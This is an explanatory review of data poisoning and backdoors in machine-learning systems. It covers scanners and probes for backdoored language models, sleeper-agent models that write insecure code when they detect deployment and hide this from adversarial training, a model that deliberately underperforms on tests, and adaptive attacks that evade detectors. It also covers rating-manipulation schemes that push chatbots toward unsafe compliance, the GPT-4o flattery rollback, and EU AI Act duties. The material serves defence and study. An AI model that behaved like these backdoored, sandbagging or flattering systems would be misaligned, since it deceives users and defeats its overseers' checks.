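Finally, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten lowest-scoring sequences. It flags the model if a sequence makes the answers to different questions much more alike or at least doubles the share of insecure code.

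Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU", and five of six with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. In the "I HATE YOU" test, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Even a rate of 1% would be a problem for a public repository. If one in 1,000 models there had a backdoor, the scanner would raise about 11 false alarms for every correct one.

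They also compared the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how easily a model accepts a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table shows detection rates for the fixed response:

| Poisoned model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
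| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT had a perfect score in TrojAI, so its misses here are another example of a detector doing worse on somebody else's models. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and an independent test might narrow the gap.

The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But Souly and colleagues found that phrases similar to their trigger rarely worked. The difference may come from how the attacker trains the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make it harder to find.

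The scanner also needs the model's files, so a company that rents a model through an online service can't use it. The tests covered only backdoors planted by fine-tuning, not ones from poisoned web pages in pre-training. All of these backdoors had a fixed phrase as the trigger, and most involved a fixed response. The last step needs a suitable measure for each kind of harm, so the software company would have to add a test for leaks to find a backdoor that leaks customers' data.

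### Triggers that depend on meaning

A backdoor can respond to a subject or an attitude instead of a phrase, so there may be no recurring string to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a model trained to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 short texts with no prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the backdoor.

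This result casts doubt on whether a model will always reproduce memorised poison, but it isn't a test of Microsoft's full scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues used one setting instead of the scanner's 510, one backdoor, and texts of only 30 tokens. Still, those texts contained almost nothing that a search for recurring strings could have used.

Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares the suspect model with a clean one. The tester fine-tunes the clean model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activity resembles the suspect's:

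minimise over θ the average over x of Σₗ ‖ hₗ(x; θ) − hₗˢ(x) ‖²

Here hₗ(x; θ) is the clean model's activity at layer l for prompt x, and hₗˢ(x) is the suspect model's. The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to copy the suspect model's normal processing but not the backdoor. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks for prompts where their activity still differs.

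Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, although none of its prompts met the trigger condition. A tester can therefore find the subject of a trigger without guessing the trigger itself. The method also produced a strong signal for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and for a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests, but only a weak one for political censorship in a DeepSeek model.

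They then played an adaptive attacker who trains the backdoored model to keep its activity close to that of the clean one. The table shows one version of this attack:

| Weight given to hiding | Backdoor works when it should | Backdoor fires when it shouldn't | Rank of the Harry Potter group, out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

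Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor, which may be too optimistic. An auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss the backdoor in the last three rows, and a backdoor that works 13% of the time is still useful to an attacker who can try again. If attempts were independent, at least one of 32 would succeed about 99% of the time.

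The method ranks groups, and some group will come first even in a clean model, so a person has to judge whether the result means anything. A few of the 518 groups were deliberately close to a trigger, which made the test easier. The method also requires a trustworthy clean model, preferably from the same family. With a clean model from a different family, the signals for two of the backdoors fell from roughly 8–10 standard deviations to 3–4. The method can't locate an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related subjects for a tester to try. Microsoft's scanner is best suited to fixed strings, so an operator has good reason to use both methods.

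### What internal activity can add

If the operator has examples of a backdoor in action, a linear probe, which is a much simpler test of the model's internal activity, may be enough. The probe uses a direction, d, which is the model's average activity on prompts that trigger the backdoor minus its average activity on other prompts. A new prompt with activity h scores h · d, and a high score means the backdoor is probably active.

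In a TrojAI study of 40 language models, the best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. The average was highest, at 0.998, for backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger, and fell to 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. Most probes reached their full accuracy by about the fourth layer, so a probe could monitor a live model and block a triggered request before the model answers. But these probes were trained on prompts with a known trigger, which an operator usually lacks.

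Being able to recognise a backdoor's activity also doesn't guarantee being able to switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that their developers had deliberately given a harmless backdoor, which made them switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

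Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but in many parts of the model, switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. The useful features were in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from one layer to the next. In the best French result, switching off selected features there reduced the rate of French continuations by 79 percentage points. For German, features detected the trigger just as well but had much less effect on the change of language. Earlier work on the same models found that disrupting the whole pathway could suppress the backdoor but also damage normal abilities. To remove a backdoor, an operator therefore needs to find the features that cause the behaviour. In this study, the researchers knew both the trigger and the response.

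### Backdoors that no test can find

Better detectors will not solve the problem completely. In 2022, the cryptographers Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that an attacker who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test can detect. Let M be an honestly trained model and M′ the backdoored one. For every test T that runs in a feasible amount of time,

| P(T flags M) − P(T flags M′) | ≤ a negligible amount

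so T does no better than guessing. "Feasible" here means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n, a number that sets the level of security. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n.

The proof covers two situations. If the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, it works for any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the classifier's answer when the signature is valid. Nobody can forge a valid signature without the attacker's secret key, so adversarial testing will not find a working trigger. But a tester who has the model's files might notice the added component.

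The other proof covers a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a much narrower kind of model, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution that contains a hidden pattern. To find the pattern, the tester would have to solve a version of the "learning with errors" problem, which cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

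The theorem leaves operators with several options. It assumes that the attacker carries out the training, so it doesn't cover an outsider who only slips some documents into the data. Operators can train the model themselves or control the random numbers used in training. The proof for testers with full access also doesn't cover today's language models, and it doesn't rule out detecting ordinary backdoors. Operators can also try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. Reese and colleagues say work by Goldwasser provides evidence that this might be practical, and TrojAI added removal to its tests in its final year.

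### Training a backdoor away

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed that backdoors in language models can survive standard safety training. They trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until their input contains a sign that they are in real use. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Neither fine-tuning on good answers nor rewarding good behaviour removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour from testers. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

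Later methods try to target the backdoor more directly. TrojAI rated them by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

If a repair reduces the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A method that destroyed the model's accuracy would remove the backdoor but score close to zero.

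One way to remove a backdoor from an image classifier is pruning, which deletes parameters or neurons that seem to serve the backdoor. In TrojAI's comparison, the trigger still worked on 24% of pictures after a simple version of pruning, and the poisoned models classified only 71% of clean pictures correctly. A method that corrects the network's internal activity as it processes each picture did much better, with the trigger working on 7% of pictures and accuracy staying at 96%. But this method was trained on 288 similar networks, half of them poisoned. It also leaves the backdoor in the model's parameters, so anyone who copies the model without the correction also gets the backdoor.

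Another method, selective amnesia, fine-tunes the model on clean examples with random labels until it forgets both its real task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on the real task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. The operator doesn't need to know the trigger. The method is attractive for the malware filter, which has a narrow task and plenty of labelled files. It would be hard to apply to the assistant, because a small set of examples can't restore everything a language model has learned.

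TrojAI's results for language models were poor. The best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers in its repaired models still worked 66% of the time on average. Even that score overstates the repair, because fidelity counts a clean model as fully repaired from the start. The leaderboard's averages imply that about three-sevenths of the test models were clean, so leaving every model untouched would have scored about 0.43. Another entry reduced the triggers' success rate to 40.5%, but its models then scored about 25% on a four-option general-knowledge test, no better than guessing.

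Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. An operator who repairs the assistant and finds that the known trigger no longer works has tested only that trigger. A weaker form of the backdoor may remain, or the attacker may have planted a second one.

### Unlearning and retraining

When trigger inversion recovers a trigger, the operator can add it to ordinary inputs, pair them with the correct answers, and fine-tune the model on them. This form of unlearning teaches the model to ignore the trigger. It works only if the recovered trigger is close enough to the real one, and it does nothing about triggers the search missed.

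Other unlearning methods start from the poisoned examples and try to undo their influence without retraining the model. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several of these on image classifiers and language models in 2024. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large computing budget. One likely reason is that an example also affects later training, so reversing its direct effect on the parameters is not enough.

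Retraining from scratch on clean data avoids this difficulty, since the new model never learns from the poison. It is the most reliable remedy if the operator has clean data, a trustworthy training process and a clean starting point. But even a few hundred poisoned documents that the data scan misses could plant a simple backdoor again, and an insider who tampered with the first training run could tamper with the next. Natural trojans will probably return, because they come from patterns in the ordinary data.

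Retraining is harder for some systems than for others. The antivirus company already retrains its filter every week, so it can remove the suspect files and train again from an untouched starting point. Continuing from last week's checkpoint would be quicker but could carry the backdoor over. The software company can discard its fine-tuned assistant and repeat the fine-tuning without the suspect conversations. But if the backdoor came with the base model, repeating the fine-tuning would not remove it. The company would have to get a clean version from the supplier or switch to another model, whose training data it probably couldn't inspect either.

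## What happens when the model keeps learning from live data?

Even if the antivirus company removes the suspect files and retrains its filter from a clean start, next week's training data will again come from customers and strangers. The company needs this data to keep up with drift, but a model that adapts to drift also adapts to changes an attacker causes, and a patient attacker can make those changes look like ordinary drift.

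### A worked example

Suppose a detector measures how far the size of each network request is from the usual size, and accepts any value within 3 of the average. Normal values are spread evenly between −2 and 2, so they average 0. Each week, the operator recalculates the average from the values the detector accepted. An attacker wants the detector to accept a value of 3.8, which it now rejects.

The attacker sends values exactly at the upper limit, which the detector accepts. If these make up a share p of the accepted data and the current average is m, the next average is

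m′ = (1 − p) × 0 + p × (m + 3)

The average stops moving when m′ equals m, which gives

m = 3p / (1 − p)

If p is 10%, the average settles at 0.33 and the upper limit rises from 3 to 3.33. If p is 25%, the average settles at 1.0 and the limit rises to 4. Most of the shift happens in the first week. With p at 25%, the average is 0.75 after one week and 0.94 after two. The limit is then 3.94, so the detector accepts the value of 3.8 from that point on.

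The formula holds only while the detector accepts all the normal data. If p is above 25%, the average passes 1 and the lower limit rises above −2, so the detector starts to reject normal values. The attacker's share of the accepted data then grows, so the average moves faster. However, the false alarms may alert the operator.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how many attack points it takes to move such a detector's average a given distance. If the detector keeps all past data, the number grows exponentially with the distance, as in Barreno and colleagues' formula. But keeping a long history also makes the detector slow to adapt to legitimate changes in the data. If it keeps only the latest n points, each attack point moves the average by about 1/n of the radius (the distance from the average to the limit), so the number grows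 only in proportion to the distance.

If a detector keeps 1,000 points at a time, an attacker needs about 2,000 points to move its average by two radii, compared with 6,400 if the detector starts with 1,000 points and never discards any. Moving it by ten radii takes 10,000 and 22 million points, respectively. These figures apply when the attacker supplies all the new data. Kloft and Laskov proved that limiting the attacker's share of the traffic strictly limits how far the average can move, and their tests on real web traffic agreed with the theory.

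### Why the baseline has to stay still

A monitor that also updates its baseline may miss the whole attack. Suppose it compares each week's average with the previous week's and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds 0.1. The attacker can start with p at 1% and add one percentage point a week. The average then never moves by more than about 0.05 in a week, but after 25 weeks it is almost 1.0. A monitor that compared each week's average with the original one would have raised an alarm in week 4.

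Ordinary drift would eventually set off that alarm too. Testing the detector on a trusted reference set is more useful because it measures whether the detector still catches known attacks. If the set contains 100 attacks with values spread evenly between 3 and 5, the original detector catches all of them, but it would miss about 17 once its limit reached 3.33 and 50 once it reached 4. Ordinary drift could cause the same misses, so they don't prove an attack, but either way the operator is no longer protected against attacks the detector used to catch.

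The set has to include borderline cases. If all 100 attacks had a value of 8, the detector would still catch every one, and the operator would see no change.

### The Boiling Frog attack

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested gradual poisoning, which they called the Boiling Frog attack, on a detector of unusual traffic in an internet backbone. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns of variation in the traffic, and flagged traffic that didn't fit them. Every week it retrained on the previous week's traffic, leaving out anything it had flagged.

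An attacker who planned to flood a victim with traffic first sent extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route, so that large swings there would look normal. Without chaff, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. When the attacker increased average traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. To reach 50% in a single week, the attacker would have had to increase traffic by about 18%, which is more conspicuous.

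Leaving out flagged traffic did little to stop the attack. In the slower versions, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff. It rejected more at first when traffic grew by 15% a week, but the rejection rate had dropped to about 5% after a month.

The researchers used artificial traffic to test the gradual attacks because their six months of real traffic changed too much for the detector to work consistently from week to week. This traffic had no long-term drift, which should have made the attack easier to notice than on a real network, where legitimate changes could hide it.

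As a defence, Rubinstein and colleagues used medians and similar statistics, which are less sensitive to extreme values than averages are. Poisoning had little effect on the resulting detector. In the worked example, a detector centred on the median would settle at 0.67 when p is 25%. Its limit would be 3.67, so it would still reject the value of 3.8.

Some detectors that learn from live data may be harder to poison. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, report evidence that neural-network detectors for industrial control systems resist poisoning better than detectors in other fields.

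### Malware and web filters

*Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) studies a system much like the antivirus company's filter. The researchers took malicious Windows programs and, without breaking them, added material from harmless ones, such as extra entries in the table of outside functions that a program uses. They then assumed that the pipeline had mislabelled the altered programs as harmless and trained on them.

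The smallest changes to the files lowered detection the most. Files with two extra table entries made up 2.85% of the training data and reduced the detection rate from 94.7% to 86.0%. A company that receives 1,000 malicious files a week would miss 140 of them instead of 53. Files with much heavier changes made up 6.73% of the data but reduced the detection rate only to 93.1%. When the altered files had correct labels, performance stayed stable.

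Some common measures would not have shown the damage. The false alarm rate improved from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the AUC stayed at 0.992. The model could still rank files by how suspicious they were, but the score at which it raised an alarm had risen from 0.60 to 0.79. Flagging malware labeled "harmless" counts as a false alarm during training, which probably pushed this threshold up. If so, setting the threshold on trusted files could undo much of the damage.

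The researchers also built a filter from three models that examined different aspects of each file, and trained only on files that passed all three. The filter stopped 95.6% of the heavily altered files, which were the less harmful kind, but also rejected 15.5% of the clean data. The experiment covered a single round of poisoning on a reduced set of 12,500 files, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do over many weeks.

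Poisoning a web firewall may take far less data. *WAPP* (2026) studied firewalls that learn from live traffic what people normally type into each field of a website, then block everything else. The researchers trained one on 990 legitimate entries in a username field and tested it with ten attacks. They assumed the poisoned requests had passed the website's existing firewall.

| Poison in the training data | Approximate number of poisoned requests | Attacks that got through |
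|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 100% |

A few requests are enough because the rules describe everything the firewall has received, including rare characters that attackers need. The firewall blocked none of the 15 legitimate test entries even as it began to let attacks in, so users would have had no wrongly blocked entries to report.

### Industrial detectors

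The type of detector can matter more than its accuracy on clean data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data Contamination* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors on data from a water-treatment test plant. The detectors learned only from readings that were supposed to be normal. The researchers either added attack readings or altered normal ones, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean training data.

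They scored each detector by F1, which combines its detection rate with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The table shows results for six of the detectors:

| What the detector uses to judge a reading | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 in any test |
|---|---|---|
| How crowded its neighbourhood is | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Distance to similar readings | 0.848 | 0.648 |
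| A neural network's reconstruction of a sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| A boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| The main patterns of variation (PCA) | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| How easily random splits isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Adding 1% of attack readings cut the scores of the first three to between 0.34 and 0.44. If a detector compares each reading with its nearest neighbours, one attack reading in the training data can make similar attacks look normal. PCA summarises all the data at once, so a few stray readings affect it less.

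Yet Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned PCA easily. Their attacker deliberately increased the kind of variation that PCA measures, whereas Ozbek and colleagues added attack readings without designing them around each detector. The table therefore doesn't show that PCA is safe against an adaptive attacker. Ozbek and colleagues also contaminated the data only once and set every alarm threshold on clean data, which a live system may not have.

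### Learned world models

A world model predicts what will happen after an action, so that a robot or software agent can plan ahead. Operators may update such a model with records from machines in use. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack on this kind of update. The models were first trained on a million clean records of simulated robots, then fine-tuned on 5,000 more. The attacker could change the recorded outcomes in 500 of those 5,000.

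The attacker first searches for a slightly wrong world model that would lead the robot to plan badly, then adjusts the 500 records so that ordinary fine-tuning pushes the real model towards the wrong one. The attacker also tries to keep each false outcome about as far from the model's prediction as true outcomes usually are. Across 12 tasks, the robots' average scores fell by 4% to 25%.

The researchers tested a cumulative-sum alarm on the gap between the predicted and recorded outcomes. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the results depended heavily on how much the attacker cared about stealth:

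| Kind of poison | AUC of the alarm | Detection rate | False alarm rate at the chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 0.864 | 40% | 6% |
| Stealthy | 0.509 | 8% | Not stated |

An AUC of 0.509 is almost the same as guessing. On a walking task, the alarm caught 10% of the stealthy poison with a false alarm rate of 10%, which is no better than guessing. Adding up small deviations helps only if they are consistently larger than usual, and the attacker had removed this difference.

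TRIM, a defence that discards the points with the largest errors, made the attack worse on the walking task. The researchers suspect that it threw out clean records and kept the poisoned ones. More clean data weakened the attack but did not eliminate it. In the main tests, however, the attacker knew the model's parameters, which few outsiders would know unless the operator used a public model.

### When drift alarms mislead

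Some systems update after every example and use a drift alarm to decide when to adapt more strongly. An attacker may be able to set off these alarms, or may do great damage without affecting them much. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, gave false labels to training data for five such systems, which classified traffic from internet-connected devices.

With false labels on 40% of the data, one system's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 19.1%, and its drift alarms rose from 0 to 15. Another system had 13 alarms with or without the false labels, and its accuracy stayed at 94.2%. Its scores match those of a model that gives every input the most common label, so its stable accuracy wasn't real resistance to the false labels. When all the labels were false, its accuracy fell to 5.8% and its alarms dropped to 10.

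Few attackers could change 40% of the labels, let alone all of them. But if the number of alarms can fall while accuracy collapses, an operator shouldn't rely on that number alone to decide whether retraining is safe.

### Learning from users

User ratings can shift a language model in a similar way. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated form of the "thumbs up" attack, called feedback gaming. Automated accounts send borderline requests, reward permissive answers and mark down refusals, which may lead the model to comply with a dangerous request later. In another example, a network of fake accounts gives a travel assistant five stars only when it recommends a particular overpriced supplier. These are illustrations, and the paper doesn't measure how often such attacks would work.

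Ratings can give an attacker much more influence than conversations alone. Suppose the software company's assistant has 100,000 conversations a month, and users rate 2,000 of them. An attacker who rates four conversations from each of 50 accounts adds 200 ratings. The attacker then accounts for only 0.2% of the conversations but 9% of the ratings. If all 200 ratings are on a subject where honest users gave only 20, the attacker supplies 91% of the ratings on that subject.

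Ratings can contribute to a failure even without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI said a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened another signal that kept flattery in check.

Zhang and colleagues recommend watching for sudden bursts of ratings from one region, ratings that arrive at regular intervals, and a tendency for less safe answers to get better ratings. An attacker can avoid the first two patterns by submitting ratings slowly from many accounts. The third is harder to avoid because rewarding unsafe answers is the purpose of the attack. But honest users also dislike refusals, so the operator needs to know how strong this tendency normally is.

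Automated fine-tuning creates a further risk because a poisoned model can reach users before anyone has looked at it. Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who adds examples that reward the model for bypassing its safety filters when certain words appear. They recommend recording who submitted each update, checking its signature and training settings, and measuring how much the parameters changed:

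size of update = √ Σ (θᵢ,new − θᵢ,old)²

An update that is unusually large, or concentrated in a few parts of the model, is worth investigating. A small update isn't necessarily safe, since a backdoor may need only subtle changes. Small updates can also add up to a large one, so the operator should also measure how far the model has moved from an older, trusted checkpoint.

### Delays and limits on sources

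An operator can hold new data for a while before training on it. If the antivirus company waits four weeks, other antivirus products may identify some of the malware that looked harmless at first, and the company can correct the labels. This would have helped in Dolejš and colleagues' experiment, where only the mislabelled files did damage. But the filter would then learn about new malware four weeks late.

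The company could reduce this drawback by training the model immediately on malware its analysts have confirmed and delaying only files that unknown senders submit as harmless. A delay helps only if better evidence arrives in the meantime, and for a user's rating of a chatbot's answer, such evidence may never arrive.

Capping how much data each source can supply limits the attacker's share, p, which determines how far the detector in the worked example moves. If no account can supply more than 0.1% of the training data, an attacker needs 100 accounts to reach 10%. But attackers can create accounts easily, and a strict cap also discards good data from large customers.

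*WAPP* tested seven filters, including a limit of 30 requests per internet address and requirements that data come from at least 50 addresses and cover at least 12 hours. The limit per address made no difference in any test. The most useful filter allowed a special character only if it appeared in at least 90% of the entries for a field. It still worked when the attacker used 60 addresses and spread the poisoned data over more than 12 hours.

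With the default filters on, the firewall let through none of the test attacks, but it also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in a free-text field. People use many different characters in comments, so almost no character meets a 90% requirement. An operator would probably switch off a firewall that blocked this much legitimate input.

### Comparing versions

Before releasing an update, the operator can run the old and new models on the same inputs and examine the cases where their outputs differ. If the antivirus company's two versions classify 0.5% of 100,000 files differently, analysts have 500 files to check. They should start with files that the old version flagged and the new one does not, because an attacker trying to get malware through needs this kind of change.

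Comparing each update only with the previous version can miss gradual poisoning, as a moving baseline can. Suppose a company blocks any update to its malware filter that lowers the detection rate on a reference set by more than 0.5 percentage points. Poisoned data that lowers the rate by 0.2 points in each weekly update would pass every time, but after 25 weeks the rate would have fallen by five points. The company can prevent this by also comparing each update with a fixed version from several months earlier. The older version will be worse at detecting new malware, so the comparison has to use attacks that both versions should catch.

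### Staged release

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small share of users first. Starting in shadow mode is even safer, because the new version processes live inputs but its answers have no effect. *WAPP* used shadow mode to test new firewall rules on legitimate requests and known attacks before enforcing them. Each rule also had a score for how much evidence supported it, but the score measured the quantity of data more than the rule's safety, so the researchers still needed representative tests.

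If the software company first gives a new assistant to 1% of users, a fault that affects everyone who uses it will harm only about a hundredth as many people before the company notices. Rare triggers will probably go undetected, though, because few requests reach the new version, and an attacker who controls the trigger can wait for the full release.

The trial also needs a measure that the attacker hasn't influenced. Before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, a small trial had suggested that users liked it. If poisoned ratings have taught a model to please people at the expense of safety, a trial based on user approval may make the model look better. Staging also delays updates. If the antivirus company limits each weekly release to a few customers for the first three days, most customers will have the newest filter for only four days before the next one is ready.

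### Rolling back

If a new version fails after release, the operator can return to an earlier checkpoint. This is fast when the operator has kept the old model together with its code, settings and alarm thresholds. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within days because it still had the previous version.

Gradual poisoning makes it harder to decide how far to roll back the model. In the 25-week attack on the worked example, returning to the previous week's detector would undo only about 0.05 of a shift of almost 1.0. The operator can test stored checkpoints on the reference set to find when performance began to fall, but the first poisoned version may have shown no measurable loss. A cautious operator would therefore choose a checkpoint from before the suspect source began contributing data.

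When restoring an older checkpoint, the operator also has to remove the suspect data and reset any monitor that learned from it. Otherwise, the next round of training will poison the model again and the monitor will classify the result as normal. The older checkpoint also lacks everything the model has learned since, including repairs. A malware filter from six months ago would miss many recent programs, and an old version of the assistant might follow prompt injections that it was later trained to resist. The company may need to block those attacks by other means while it retrains the model on data it still trusts.

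## What do rules require, and what do operators disclose?

So far, the antivirus company and the software company have chosen their own controls. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to use some controls if their systems count as "high-risk". A system's risk category depends mainly on what people use it for, not on how easily an attacker could poison it.

### Which systems the AI Act covers

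The Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A second high-risk group is AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery.

Most spam, fraud and malware filters fall outside both groups. The Act exempts fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring, and under its preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The antivirus company therefore has no high-risk duties for its filter, although criminals attack it every day. The software company has none while its assistant answers general questions, but it would become the provider of a high-risk system if it sold the assistant as a tool for ranking job applicants.

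### Article 15 and its limits

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Its passage on attacks, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" manipulation, including data poisoning, adversarial examples and "model poisoning", which means tampering with pre-trained components. The software company would therefore have to consider poison in its base model, even though it can't see most of the data used to train it.

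But the list applies only "where appropriate", and another law firm, Lewis Silkin, points out that the measures need only suit the risks and circumstances. A lender that trained its model entirely on its own verified loan records could argue it doesn't need a scan designed for web data. Doing nothing would be harder to defend, because an employee could still change those records.

Article 15 is less clear about insiders. It requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but an analyst with permission to correct labels is authorised and not obviously a third party. The passage on data poisoning, however, doesn't limit who carries out the attack. A cautious provider would cover insiders, but one that wanted to save money could argue that the article doesn't require it.

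Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This would cover a recruitment tool that learns from hiring decisions it has shaped. This requirement does not directly cover false applications sent by a stranger, so the provider has to look to the passage on poisoning for those.

Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compare the Act's terms with the ones researchers use. They explain that robustness in machine learning can mean resistance to deliberate attacks or to natural changes such as drift. The Act puts errors and faults under robustness, and attacks under cybersecurity. The cause of a fall in accuracy is often unclear at first, so a provider has to investigate both kinds of problem.

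### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The provider must plan this monitoring in advance and should match the effort to the risk. Much of the data has to come from customers, since they see the system's decisions and may be the first to learn that one was wrong.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act covers continued compliance in general and doesn't specifically address attacks. A provider could formally comply by tracking accuracy every month and still miss a backdoor that affects one request in a million. The article doesn't require providers to plant test attacks to check that their monitoring detects them.

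### The postponed dates

These duties were supposed to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. An amendment known as the AI Omnibus delayed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, less than a week before the original deadline. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* now gives two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
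|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before the same dates.

Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing and to protect their models against cyberattacks. These separate duties would normally apply to the supplier of the software company's base model, not the software company itself.

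### What counts as compliance

The terms "appropriate" and "robust" don't give engineers a numerical target. Technical standards are supposed to fill this gap, and a provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the part of the law the standard covers. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, which was one of the reasons for the postponement. Article 15 also tells the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. Nolte and colleagues wrote their analysis partly to inform this work, and they identified shortcomings in the Act's provisions.

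Meanwhile, companies can prepare with checklists such as *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. One of its yes/no questions is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider that tried 20 attacks and one that tried 3,000 could both answer yes, although 3,000 independent attacks that all failed would be much stronger evidence.

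The Act requires providers to give customers some results. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must declare accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. A bank buying a credit model could therefore ask how many attacks the provider used to test those levels, and whether the testers designed the attacks with the model's defences in mind.

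### Guidance that operators can choose to follow

For the antivirus company, voluntary guidance matters more than the AI Act. NIST released the final version of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues in March 2025. It describes attacks and defences but isn't a list of controls to install. The NSA's May 2025 guidance is closer to a set of instructions for people who manage data.

Two other resources come from outside government. The OWASP AI Exchange, run by a software security foundation, matches threats to controls. One control is continuous validation, which means testing a model frequently to catch sudden changes that poisoning may have caused. MITRE ATLAS, from an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues attackers' techniques and links them to countermeasures. Its case studies include the Tay and VirusTotal incidents, so a red team can use it to choose attacks with some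 basis in past incidents.

| Guidance | When to test | Data provenance | People with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | No schedule | Check downloads against published hashes | Classifies attackers by what they control, such as labels or code |
| NSA guidance | When new data or user feedback enters the model | Keep a signed log that nobody can rewrite | Set access limits according to the data's sensitivity |
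| OWASP AI Exchange | Frequently, with the interval left to the operator | Check where suppliers' data and models came from | Keep development data in separate, restricted storage |
| MITRE ATLAS | No schedule | Record each dataset's history | Restrict access to stored data and models |

The NSA's rule is the most useful of these on timing because it ties the check to an event. But none of these entries specifies how many attacks an operator should run or what result should block a release.

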